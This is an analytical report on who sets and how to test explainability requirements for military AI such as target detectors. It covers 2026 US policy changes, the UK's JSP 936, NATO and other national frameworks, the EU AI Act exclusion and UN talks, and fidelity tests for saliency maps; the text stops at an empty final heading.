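In a memo dated 9 January, the Department of War (2026) set out its strategy for becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. Secretary Pete Hegseth named seven pace-setting projects, including AI agents for battle management and a plan to give three million staff access to leading commercial models.

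One passage of Hegseth's memo redefines Responsible AI without mentioning the 2020 principles, which therefore remain in place. Hegseth rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and models whose suppliers' usage policies might limit lawful military applications. CDAO had 90 days to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for buying models. It also had to bring the department's other AI guidance into line with the memo.

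Objectivity and explainability are different properties. Testers could measure a language model's objectivity by asking it a fixed set of questions and marking the answers, without learning anything about how the model reached them. Objectivity in the sense of political neutrality hardly applies to the vehicle detector, although the detector is biased towards snow.

Hegseth also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. A dispute over such terms soon began. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon took coercive action in February and March against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The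 important point for explainability is that a right to "any lawful use" of a model does not include a right to see its training data or weights.

CDAO must also get the latest commercial models to users within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time to recheck an explanation method on each new version, on top of all the other testing. The rule targets frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, so it may never apply to a detector trained on drone photographs.

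The broadest change is a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. Hegseth lists test and evaluation, certification and contracting among the areas where he wants "blockers" removed. The ethical principles, the tenets and directive 3000.09 are all non-statutory, so on a plain reading the board could waive any of them. However, the memo names none of them, and the directive has its own, narrower waiver procedure. The board cannot waive the modest duties that Congress has enacted.

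Nowhere does the memo require explanations. "Interpretable" appears once, where Hegseth describes an intelligence project that should put pressure on adversaries "with interpretable results".

### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, on 5 June 2026. It replaces a 2024 Biden administration memorandum and its associated guidance. That guidance included minimum risk-management practices for high-impact uses of AI. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), an article in Small Wars Journal, describes the new memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

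Agencies must now ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The definitions matter here, because none of them requires anyone to know why a system did something:

- A reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- A robust system keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions.
- A steerable system is one whose internal behaviour people can shape to pursue given objectives.
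- A controllable system is one that people can monitor and correct.

A unit could call the vehicle detector controllable if it tracked the error rate and switched the software off when errors rose. Robustness is a harder test, and a strict tester would fail the detector if it performed poorly in a muddy field. Engineers might need to understand a network's inner workings to steer it, but the memorandum requires only that the network can be steered.

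Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help an investigator more than any of the four definitions because, if agencies enforce it, it should be easier to establish which version of a model was running on the day of a mistaken strike.

The memorandum also gave agencies 90 days to write a governance policy for AI in national security systems and 120 days to submit standard methods for testing. The policy should match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. The testing methods could still include explanations as a tool for testers.

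### The argument over speed

Hegseth mainly argues that military AI is a race, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Commercial models improve so quickly that a force using last year's version gives up an advantage. In a January speech quoted by NPR, Hegseth complained of staffing and committee cycles that take months or years. The White House adds that rivals are already deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the June memorandum as a way to get the most advanced, secure and reliable systems to the troops.

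Hegseth also argues that the department should learn from use by putting AI into operators' hands, collecting their feedback within days and updating the software faster than an enemy can adapt. This argument has some merit, because people who use a system every day find faults that reviewers miss. But they find only the faults that appear in the conditions they work in. A unit that received the vehicle detector in December might send back good reports all winter. If the detector then failed in spring, an operator might still never learn that a vehicle destroyed at long range was a farm lorry.

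Senator Ruben Gallego made the critics' case in a letter to Hegseth a week after the June memorandum, which had ordered an update of directive 3000.09 within 90 days. Gallego (2026) warns that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. He argues, in effect, that carelessness could reduce the military reach that speed is supposed to protect. An adversary would also have a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had fielded in haste.

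EPIC, a privacy group, criticizes the memorandum on different grounds in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), saying it only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

Other critics say speed and care are compatible. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University thinks responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI" (quoted in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The Pentagon itself argued in 2022 that responsible AI would speed up adoption, because people hesitate to use tools they don't trust. Klare's remark about the green light fits this view.

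Neither Hegseth's memo nor Gallego's letter gives figures for how long the reviews take or how many faults they catch, though both matter a great deal to the argument. Explanation is also nearly absent from the argument. Gallego's six questions cover matters such as friendly fire, enemy manipulation and civilian harm, but none is about whether an operator can find out why a system chose a target.

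### What the October 2026 review found

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the special operations and cyber commands, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Their projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

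In four of the ten cases, officials said that no requirements for the project matched the Responsible AI tenets. Officials in seven cases expected someone to continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and those in the other three didn't know whether anyone would. Six offices had identified risks in operational use and four had not. Nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so.

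The four cases suggest that a policy can exist for years without appearing in the documents that suppliers and testers work from. They do not show that those systems were unsafe, and Czyz noted that some of the projects were at an early stage. They also do not show how many systems could explain their outputs, because the tenets do not cover that.

In a written answer, the Air Force reported that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency in their data, algorithms or characteristics, more than five years after the department had adopted a principle that calls for auditable data sources. The remedy would have to come mainly through contracts, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) had already recommended that agencies learn more from their past AI purchases. The Marine Corps, also in a written answer, reported that Responsible AI tools were not available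 on classified systems, where a targeting model would probably run.

GAO also found that the department's central work on Responsible AI had slowed. According to CDAO's records, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were unfinished in April 2026. CDAO's Responsible AI Division had authority for ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, but had filled only three by February. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during those months.

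GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, according to NPR.

The survey covered fewer than 3% of the department's AI projects, and GAO warned against generalising from it. The department had counted 378 projects by February 2026, and EconoTimes reports that officials thought the true number was probably higher. Officials were also describing their own projects, which might make the results look better than they should. The survey closed five months before Hegseth's strategy appeared, so it cannot show the strategy's effects, although GAO updated its case summaries to March 2026.

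### What is in force in December 2026

The ethical principles still stand, and in October 2026 GAO treated them as the basis of Responsible AI. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), as GAO still called it that month, also remains but has less standing. It reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when the department placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

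The status of directive 3000.09 is less certain. The president's 90-day deadline for updating it passed on 3 September. No new text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is probably still in force. The Secretary must notify Congress of a change, but that does not guarantee prompt publication. A revision must be consistent with the June memorandum, which does not require the department to keep the words "explainable by relevant personnel".

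Congress could write the rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for 2027 on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would make the directive's review process a statutory duty, beyond the authority of the Barrier Removal Board. It would also create a store of reports on failures and near misses, and have the Pentagon's operational test office check that weapons work against enemies who adapt. The administration had just proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. A separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), is also meant to make the Pentagon's use of AI secure and accountable. Neither is binding unless Congress enacts it.

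The committee's draft would also require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The vehicle detector could easily store the data, which would be the picture, the score and the software version. Its logic would be harder to record because the detector has no written rule to store. A supplier might hand over the network's millions of weights, which would be complete but unreadable, or a readable saliency map that may be wrong. If the wording becomes law, the Pentagon will have to decide whether either of these meets the requirement.

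## Who sets explainability requirements in Britain, NATO and elsewhere

British policy goes further than the Pentagon's in one respect, because it covers a system's outputs as well as its technology and data. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2022. One of these, "understanding", requires the relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems "and their outputs", and requires designers to build in the means for them to do so. The ministry's 2024 directive, JSP 936, sets out how staff should apply the principles.

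### What JSP 936 makes compulsory

In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory action, and "should" marks good practice that staff ought to follow as far as possible. Most of its sentences about explanations use "should".

| Duty under JSP 936 | Force | What it could mean for the vehicle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Identify everyone who deals with the AI and work out how much each group needs to understand | Must | List the testers, operators and commanders, with the needs of each |
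| Analyse data, algorithms and models for unwanted bias that could cause harm | Must | Ask what the photographs of armour have in common |
| Identify digital systems that contain AI | Must | Mark the software as AI-based |
| Suit explanations to each group | Should | Give developers saliency maps and commanders a plain account of the limits |
| Design the model to explain its outputs and show its uncertainty | Should | Put a map and an error estimate beside the label |
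| Apply explainability to the user interface | Should | Let the operator call up the map without leaving the video |
| Identify other sources when the AI advises an operator | Should | Point the operator to a second camera |

A team could therefore meet every compulsory requirement without explaining any label to the operator. It would have to analyse what the operator needs, but it might conclude that error rates and a training course were enough. The ministry's view that performance matters most would support that conclusion.

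Two of the compulsory duties make it harder to avoid explanation altogether. The team must carry out an analysis for bias, which might reveal the snow in the training photographs. Where harm may arise, the team's plans for monitoring and reducing it must include "sufficient understanding of the AI behaviour". If testers found that the detector labelled farm lorries "armoured", the team would have to learn something about the cause, and a saliency map or a masking test would be an obvious way to start.

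### Human involvement

The directive sets firmer requirements for human involvement and accountability than for explanations. For every agreed use of a system, the team must state where humans are involved and who is ultimately accountable, and must review this if the use changes. It must also analyse how tasks are divided between people and the AI, to ensure that humans remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. Users must take part in development and testing, including after developers retrain a model. For example, if the supplier retrained the detector with photographs of tanks on mud, crews would need to be involved in testing the new version.

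The ministry's standard is "context-appropriate human involvement", which sets no minimum. An operator who approves each strike could satisfy it, and perhaps so could a commander who sets limits before launch. The campaign group Drone Wars UK, quoted in Computer Weekly, calls the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That is a fair complaint from outside the ministry, since the public can't see how a team has applied the standard. Reviewers inside the ministry at least have a definite written account of each use to question.

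Human involvement also doesn't guarantee understanding. An operator with full authority to reject a label may not know whether the model based it on the vehicle or the snow. The directive deals with this mainly through training, which has to include unusual cases that strain the operator and the AI. The analysis of training needs should consider how users will learn to calibrate their trust. For important or risky decisions, a subject expert should make additional checks on the output.

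### Who has to comply

JSP 936 is a directive that applies to all MOD staff, including researchers, buyers, project teams, policy makers and end users. It covers every stage of a system's life, from the first research to disposal. New projects must follow it as soon as someone sees that AI might be used. Older AI should meet it as far as possible.

The policy is internal to the MOD and not an act of Parliament, so it reaches suppliers mainly through contracts. It requires MOD teams to make a supplier demonstrate its competence, but only recommends that the contract cover access to data, algorithms and models and address people's need to understand the AI. If a contract left these out, the supplier could probably keep the detector's weights and training photographs secret.

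Foreign AI has to meet the same policy, and a senior officer in the organisation that uses it must be satisfied that it does, which could become demanding. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes Britain's continuing reliance on American technology and an agreement signed with Ukraine in August 2026 that will let Britain train military AI on battlefield data. Under the directive, someone must assure and record where all such data came from, starting at the point of collection, but a soldier who saves drone video during a battle is unlikely to have kept careful notes.

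Cole and Wilkinson call for safeguards such as mandatory testing and transparency about how the ministry puts AI into use. JSP 936 already formally requires testing, including at the edges of the operational design domain. The duty to be transparent to the public is weaker, because the ministry promises only as much transparency as security allows.

### What happens when a system can't comply

The ministry accepts that some AI can't meet every requirement. A team may then depart from the directive, a step the ministry calls *tailoring*, but it must assess and manage the additional risk. Suppose a radar classifier was more accurate than every alternative, but no available method explained its outputs faithfully. The team could record the gap, restrict the classifier to terrain on which it had been tested, and have an analyst check each result.

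Higher ethical risks need more senior approval. Minor and moderate risks can stay within the organisation that runs the project, larger ones go to ministry-wide committees, and critical ones go to the second permanent secretary (one of the ministry's top officials) or, exceptionally, to a minister. The rating is based on residual risk, which is the risk that remains once controls are in place and working as intended. This is a weakness for explainability, because a project team that is too confident in its analyst's check may underrate the risk and keep the decision at a lower level.

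Teams can tailor the directive only within limits. If confidence in a system is too difficult to establish, the ministry "must not" adopt AI for that purpose. Staff must also withdraw any system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The Pentagon's new board can waive a requirement outright, whereas a British team that departs from the directive remains responsible for the risk.

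The cover note softens these requirements by describing the directive as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist in 2024. It tells organisations that can't fully comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance, but sets no deadline.

### Civil standards first

Programmes should use civil standards where possible, after checking that they apply, and military standards for the additional requirements of military use. They must also review the latest government and commercial standards, including optional ones. This makes sense for explainability because civil bodies have done more of the work on it. For example, IEEE 7001 is an engineering standard that grades a system's transparency separately for groups such as users and accident investigators.

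The ministry's main software safety standard covers machine learning but no other kind of AI, and its human factors policy doesn't specifically address AI. A civil standard can therefore provide a structure for a requirement, but a team can't use it to determine whether a saliency map remains faithful on a radar image.

### Who checks

Each of the ministry's organisations has a Responsible AI Senior Officer and must provide an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a public summary of these officers' first statements, lists 17 organisations with such an officer, including the Army, the nuclear weapons company AWE and the Oil and Pipeline Agency.

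These officers make sure that processes exist, but they don't test or certify systems, and most risks stay with the people who run each project. The ministry takes advice on its principles and policies from an ethics panel it set up in 2021, with members from defence, universities, industry and civil society. The ministry therefore checks its own work, and a project's own testers would have to catch an explanation that was reassuring but false.

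The MOD says its work on responsible AI is at "a formative stage". Every statement identified a need for more qualified staff. Organisations also reported a pressing need for more consistent contract terms, which matters because contracts are the main way to get information from a supplier. The summary doesn't give the number of systems that meet the understanding principle.

Later evidence also points to light central control. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that a freedom of information request showed this lack of tracking and that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces. JSP 936 requires documents made with AI to be clearly labelled. The finding suggests that nobody at the centre could say how often staff add the label, though it doesn't prove a breach, because low-risk work with common office tools is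 exempt. Cockburn and Farrow (2026) reviewed the directive's requirements in *AI Assurance in UK Defence* and also found practical difficulties in applying them.

Part 2 of the directive, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from an AI ethics tool made with the ministry's science laboratory. The Defence AI Centre has, however, published a handbook for practitioners. Whittaker writes in *AI and Defence* that it follows the life of an AI system within the framework of JSP 936.

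The directive may be due for change. Staff had an internal version by May 2024, six months before the public one, according to minutes from the MOD (2024). The ministry committed to reviewing the directive at least every two years, and even counting from the public version, that period ended in November 2026. No later version appears to be public.

### NATO's principle

In October 2021, NATO's members approved the alliance's first AI strategy, which contains six principles for the use of AI. Under the principle of "explainability and traceability", AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent". This includes ways to verify and validate them "at either a NATO and/or national level".

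Under that last phrase, each member can do its own checking. One country might require a saliency map for the vehicle detector, another might accept a list of the training photographs, and both could say they had followed the principle. The principle is a political commitment, and the alliance cannot stop a member from buying a system that falls short of it.

NATO set up a Data and AI Review Board to help put the principles into practice. NATO describes it as a forum for members and a focal point for the alliance's work on responsible AI, a more limited role than a regulator's. In February 2023 the board began writing a certification standard to turn the principles into concrete checks, and it was due to finish by the end of that year. In November 2024 the UK's directive still described the standard as under development.

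NATO (2023) singled out governability, traceability and reliability as the qualities the standard would cover. It left out explainability, although explainability and traceability belong to the same principle. The omission may only reflect what is easiest to certify. An inspector can check whether a system keeps logs, but would need an agreed test to judge whether its explanations are good.

The principle could become a duty in several ways. A member can write it into national policy, and the UK says its own principles are closely aligned with NATO's. Members could adopt a technical standard and agree to implement it. NATO also buys systems itself and can set its own conditions in those contracts. In 2025 it acquired a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which brings battlefield data together for commanders.

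Joint operations may shape explainability requirements more than any of these. If a British commander received the label "armoured" from an ally's detector, British policy would require a senior officer to be satisfied that the detector met British principles. If an ally couldn't provide evidence that its detector met such principles, its partners might not use its data.

### India, Australia and Japan

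India's Chief of Defence Staff launched a framework for Evaluating Trustworthy AI in October 2024. It is meant for the armed forces and the people who develop and evaluate their systems. It has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Explanations fit most naturally under transparency. The framework's strength is that it gives evaluators criteria for assessing trustworthiness. Because it is guidance, its effect depends on whether the services put those criteria into their purchasing requirements.

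Australia's best-known text is *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a report by Devitt, Gan, Scholz and Bolia that the country's defence science organisation released in 2021. It divides the subject into responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability, with a question under each. The traceability question is how the actions of AI are recorded, which mainly matters to investigators.

The Australian report also includes a checklist and a table of risks that small projects can use. On a larger project, the contractor would write a plan showing how it will meet legal and ethical requirements. If the plan is part of the contract, the contractor has to think about explanation earlier. The report is advice from scientists, not government policy, so no project has to use it unless someone in authority requires it.

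Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 on the responsible use of AI in equipment research and development. They class equipment as high-risk or low-risk, largely by how the AI affects its destructive power, and high-risk projects go through a legal and policy review. The technical requirements include verifiability, transparency and proper understanding among operators. Japan also rules out developing fully autonomous lethal weapons that allow no human involvement.

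The Japanese guidelines apply early, when a team can still choose an interpretable model or decide what to log. But because they address research and development, they may not cover finished commercial products, the form in which much military AI now arrives. JSP 936 covers both cases and is the most detailed of the four documents. It is also the only one that separates compulsory actions from recommended ones sentence by sentence, which makes it easy to see that it rarely uses "must" about explanations.

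### The EU's exclusion of military systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the strongest civilian law on explainability, but Article 2 excludes AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by governments or private companies. According to the Act's preamble, national security is the responsibility of the member states, and public international law is a more suitable framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force.

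The important word for suppliers is "exclusively". The vehicle detector could fall on either side of the line:

- If the supplier sells it only to armies, the Act doesn't apply.
- If the supplier markets one product to both armies and border police, the Act applies to that product, and the supplier has to meet any duties that come with the police use.
- If an army buys a detector made for monitoring traffic, the army's use is outside the Act, but the supplier still has its duties towards civil customers.

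Those duties depend on the civil use. The Act is strictest about uses it classes as high-risk, such as software that selects job applicants. Article 13 will require these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must also describe any features that help to explain the output. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a high-risk system contributed to, but someone whose lorry a military detector picks out has no equivalent right.

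An army may still benefit indirectly from the Act if it buys the same product as civil customers, because it can ask for the instructions and explanation features the supplier has already had to produce. The instructions will describe performance in civil conditions, so testers would have to measure it again for snow, radar or an enemy who interferes. A supplier could also make a separate military version, which would be exempt from all the Act's duties.

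The exclusion is less clear for ordinary administration. A defence ministry that uses commercial software to hire civilian clerks is acting much like any other employer, and it would be hard to argue that the purpose is exclusively military.

### The Red Cross and the UN

The International Committee of the Red Cross has the most demanding position on explainability in weapons. It regards black-box weapons as indiscriminate by nature. In 2021 it recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", as well as those designed to target people. It wants limits on other autonomous weapons, for example on the types of target and on where and for how long they may operate.

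The Red Cross's 2021 wording joins three demands with "and", so good predictions wouldn't be enough. A munition guided by the vehicle detector would fail if nobody could explain why it chose its targets, even if it struck armour reliably all winter. British policy, by contrast, would allow a team to rely on the test results. The Red Cross text is still open to argument, because it refers to explaining a weapon's *effects*. An engineer might say that knowing which shapes and backgrounds triggered an attack was enough to explain the effects, even if nobody had traced the network's arithmetic. "Sufficiently" would also need a definition before anyone could test against it.

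The Red Cross can't bind states, so they would have to accept such a rule themselves. The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 2023 the members told a group of experts to draft elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the work and produced a series of drafts. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states supported it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

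States could have opened treaty negotiations at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, but did not because Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). They agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to opposition from Russia and the United States.

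The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). Any state can block a consensus, so this process is unlikely to produce a binding rule on explanations soon. Even a successful treaty on autonomous weapons would probably exclude software that only labels video for analysts, as the Pentagon's weapons directive does.

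Other UN discussions cover military AI more broadly but have produced no binding rules. In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The minister's reply, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), mentions a UN resolution that Britain co-sponsored, an international process on responsible military AI, and work with NATO, but no treaty.

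### The requirements side by side

| Body and text | Wording that bears on explanation | Legal force | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, JSP 936 | Relevant people must appropriately understand systems and their outputs | Compulsory for MOD staff, with tailoring | The ministry's own organisations, through annual statements |
| NATO, 2021 principles | "Appropriately understandable and transparent" | Political commitment | NATO, the member state or both |
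| India, 2024 framework | Transparency | Guidance | Evaluators of each system |
| Australia, 2021 method | A record of the AI's actions | Advice | The project team or contractor |
| Japan, 2025 guidelines | Verifiability, transparency and operators' understanding | Ministry guidelines for research and development | The defence ministry |
| EU, AI Act | Users can interpret the output of high-risk systems | Law, except for exclusively military, defence or national security uses | Civil authorities |
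| Red Cross, 2021 position | Effects sufficiently understood, predicted and explained | Recommendation to states | Nobody |
| UN expert group | No agreed instrument | None yet | Nobody |

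## How an explainability requirement is written and tested

A tester can't pass or fail the vehicle detector on whether people "appropriately understand" it, so to bind a supplier, a ministry has to turn those words into a task that the product either performs or doesn't. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, say the ministry should do this while specifying what it wants, before it invites bids, and that the requirements should be "explicit, testable and contractable". Doing it later may be too late, because the supplier may already have chosen the model and decided what it will record.

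An explainability requirement has to specify who needs the explanation, what it should explain, when it must arrive, what form it should take, and how to measure whether it passes. "The system shall be explainable to operators" specifies only who needs the explanation. A supplier could satisfy that requirement with a heat map unrelated to the network's calculation.

### Choosing the kind of explanation

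Sheh and Monteath sort explanations along three dimensions, which they designed for matching what an application needs with what a technique can supply.

- *Source* is where the information comes from. An *introspective* explanation comes from the process that made the decision. A *post hoc rationalisation* comes from watching that process from outside. Many techniques fall somewhere between the two.
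- *Depth* is how far back the explanation goes. An *attribute* explanation covers what the model did with the input, as a saliency map or a decision tree does. A *model* explanation adds how the training data led to that behaviour.
- *Scope* is what the explanation is for. A *justification* accounts for one decision or a group of them. A *teaching* explanation helps someone understand the model more widely, for instance by showing how far an input must change before the answer does.

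Applied to the vehicle detector, the categories give each person a different request:

| Person | Source | Depth | Scope | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Post hoc, after a fidelity test | Attribute | Justification | Mark what most affected this label |
| Tester | Post hoc, after a fidelity test | Attribute | Teaching | Show how the score changes as mud replaces snow |
| Developer | Either | Model | Teaching | Find the photographs that taught the detector to use snow |
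| Investigator | Introspective | Model | Justification | Establish why this version labelled this lorry "armoured" |

The investigator's row contains the hardest requirement to meet. Sheh and Monteath think forensic and compliance work needs the true reason for a decision, and they advise "extreme caution" with techniques that don't readily supply it. A neural network is one such technique. The ministry could insist on an interpretable model, but one may not exist for this task. It could drop the requirement and rely on logs and the ability to rerun the detector. Or it could accept a post hoc explanation and test its fidelity, which is probably the realistic choice for image-processing software.

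Sheh and Monteath suggest that a plausible explanation may serve users of everyday products better than a true one, if it fits the behaviour they are likely to see. That may be harmless in a service robot, but it would not help an operator who has to spot wrong labels. A military requirement should therefore specify fidelity for ordinary users too.

Two saliency maps can fall into the same categories even if only one is faithful. The categories don't measure quality, so the pass mark has to come from outside the scheme.

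### What the standards supply

NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is a good starting point for the wording. Under its principles, a system gives reasons for its outputs, its intended users can understand those reasons, the reasons accurately describe how it reached the outputs, and it operates only in the conditions it was designed for and when its confidence is high enough. The third principle separates the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. Under the fourth, a detector trained in winter should not label vehicles in spring.

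IEEE 7001, an engineering standard, grades a system's transparency to each audience from level 0 to level 5. For users, the lower levels cover documents and training material. At level 3 a user can ask the system why it just did something, and at level 4 what it would do in some other situation. A ministry could require level 3 for operators and compare bids on that basis. But a level 3 system could still give false answers, because the levels describe the kinds of explanation a system offers, not their accuracy.

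In 2025 the standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification that describes explanation methods and the aims, users and stages of a system's life that they suit. In Britain, Defence Standard 00-056 requires contractors to support a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Fidelity test results could be part of that evidence.

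None of these documents sets a pass mark that a tester could apply to a saliency map. This is reasonable, since a tolerable error rate depends on the consequences of an error, but it means the project team has to choose a threshold and defend it.

### Testing fidelity by changing the picture

Nobody has a list of the network's true reasons to compare a map with, so testers change something and check whether the result is what they would expect if the map were faithful.

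Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed two such tests along with RISE. In the *deletion* test, the kind Van Looy used on sonar pictures, the tester removes parts of the picture, starting with those the map marks as most important, and the score should fall quickly. In the *insertion* test, the tester starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the parts in the same order, and the score should rise quickly.

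For example, in the invented scores for the tank on snow, one map ranks the snow first, as the Shapley values did, and another ranks the barrel and tracks first. Most analysts would find the second map more convincing.

| Map's ranking | Scores during deletion | Average | Scores during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, barrel, tracks | 0.90, 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.10, 0.50, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.60 |
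| Barrel, tracks, snow | 0.90, 0.70, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.10, 0.40, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.50 |

Each average is the mean height of a line drawn through the four scores. The map that ranks snow first does better on both tests, although it looks worse to a person.

In these tests, the score may fall simply because a picture with holes in it is unlike the training pictures. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), by Hooker and colleagues, avoids this problem by deleting the marked pixels from the whole training set and training a new network on what remains. Several popular methods then did no better than a random choice of pixels. But the buyer needs to know about the network it is buying, and this method tests a new one. *F-Fidelity* (2025), by Zheng and colleagues, instead briefly trains the existing network further on randomly masked pictures, so that its training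 includes pictures with gaps, and then limits how much is removed at once. This still alters the network a little, and it requires access to the weights.

Tomsett and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020) that fidelity measures could be statistically unreliable and inconsistent with one another, so a ranking of methods by one measure might not hold under another. A contract requirement that "the map shall pass a deletion test" is therefore too loose unless it also specifies the size of the deleted patches, what replaces them and how the tester calculates the result.

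### Scrambling the weights and repeating the explanation

Another test changes the model by replacing its trained weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues did this layer by layer, starting nearest the output, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that stays the same can't depend on that learning. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but maps from guided backpropagation, known for its crisp outlines, barely changed when the upper layers were random. LayerCAM failed a similar check reported in 2026, which suggests the problem persists in newer methods.

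A map that fails this test is of little use for explaining what the network learned, but passing shows only that the map responds to the weights, not that it is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, goes further, arguing that researchers should treat every explanation as a statistical estimate, test it against explicit alternatives and report its uncertainty.

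Testers can also repeat the explanation. They run the software again on the same picture, which matters for methods that rely on random samples, and on copies with tiny changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input and take the largest result among nearby inputs:

$$L(x) = \max_{x' \in N(x)} \frac{\lVert E(x) - E(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

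Here $E(x)$ is the explanation for picture $x$, and $N(x)$ is a set of pictures close to it. A low $L$ means the explanation is stable but not necessarily faithful, since software that always marked the same spot would score a perfect zero. An unstable explanation isn't always wrong, because if the network itself reacts sharply to a small change in the picture, a faithful map should change too.

People can manipulate explanations to hide what a model relies on, which is a further reason for a buyer to run these tests itself.

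### When methods disagree

A buyer may not avoid these problems by running two methods and trusting them when they agree, because explanation methods often disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, and found that they often differed in which features they ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. The data scientists interviewed for the paper had no principled way to settle such conflicts and tended to rely on a favourite method or their own intuition.

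Some disagreement between explanation methods is legitimate because they define importance differently. Agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because two methods that both replace missing features with black can share the same error. It seems better to test the detector directly when the methods disagree than to require agreement in a contract.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that some attribution methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near a given input. The result applies to model families as flexible as neural networks and to methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. Complete means that the attributions add up to the change in score, and linear means that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their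 attributions.

An example with one feature shows why. Let $s$ be the share of the frame that snow covers. A detector's score is 0.10 when $s = 0$ and 0.50 when $s = 0.6$. With bare ground as the baseline, both integrated gradients and SHAP must then attribute 0.40 to snow. Suppose two detectors fit these numbers. The first detector's score climbs steadily with snow, while the second's peaks at $s = 0.5$ and is already falling at $s = 0.6$. Both detectors get the same attribution, even though more snow would raise the first score and lower the second.

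The theorem concerns what these methods can guarantee, so attributions may still be informative for a network that happens to behave simply. But the user can't tell from the attribution alone whether the network does. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then running the model repeatedly to solve it. If a commander wants to know what heavier snow would do, a tester can add snow to the picture and read the score.

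### An example clause

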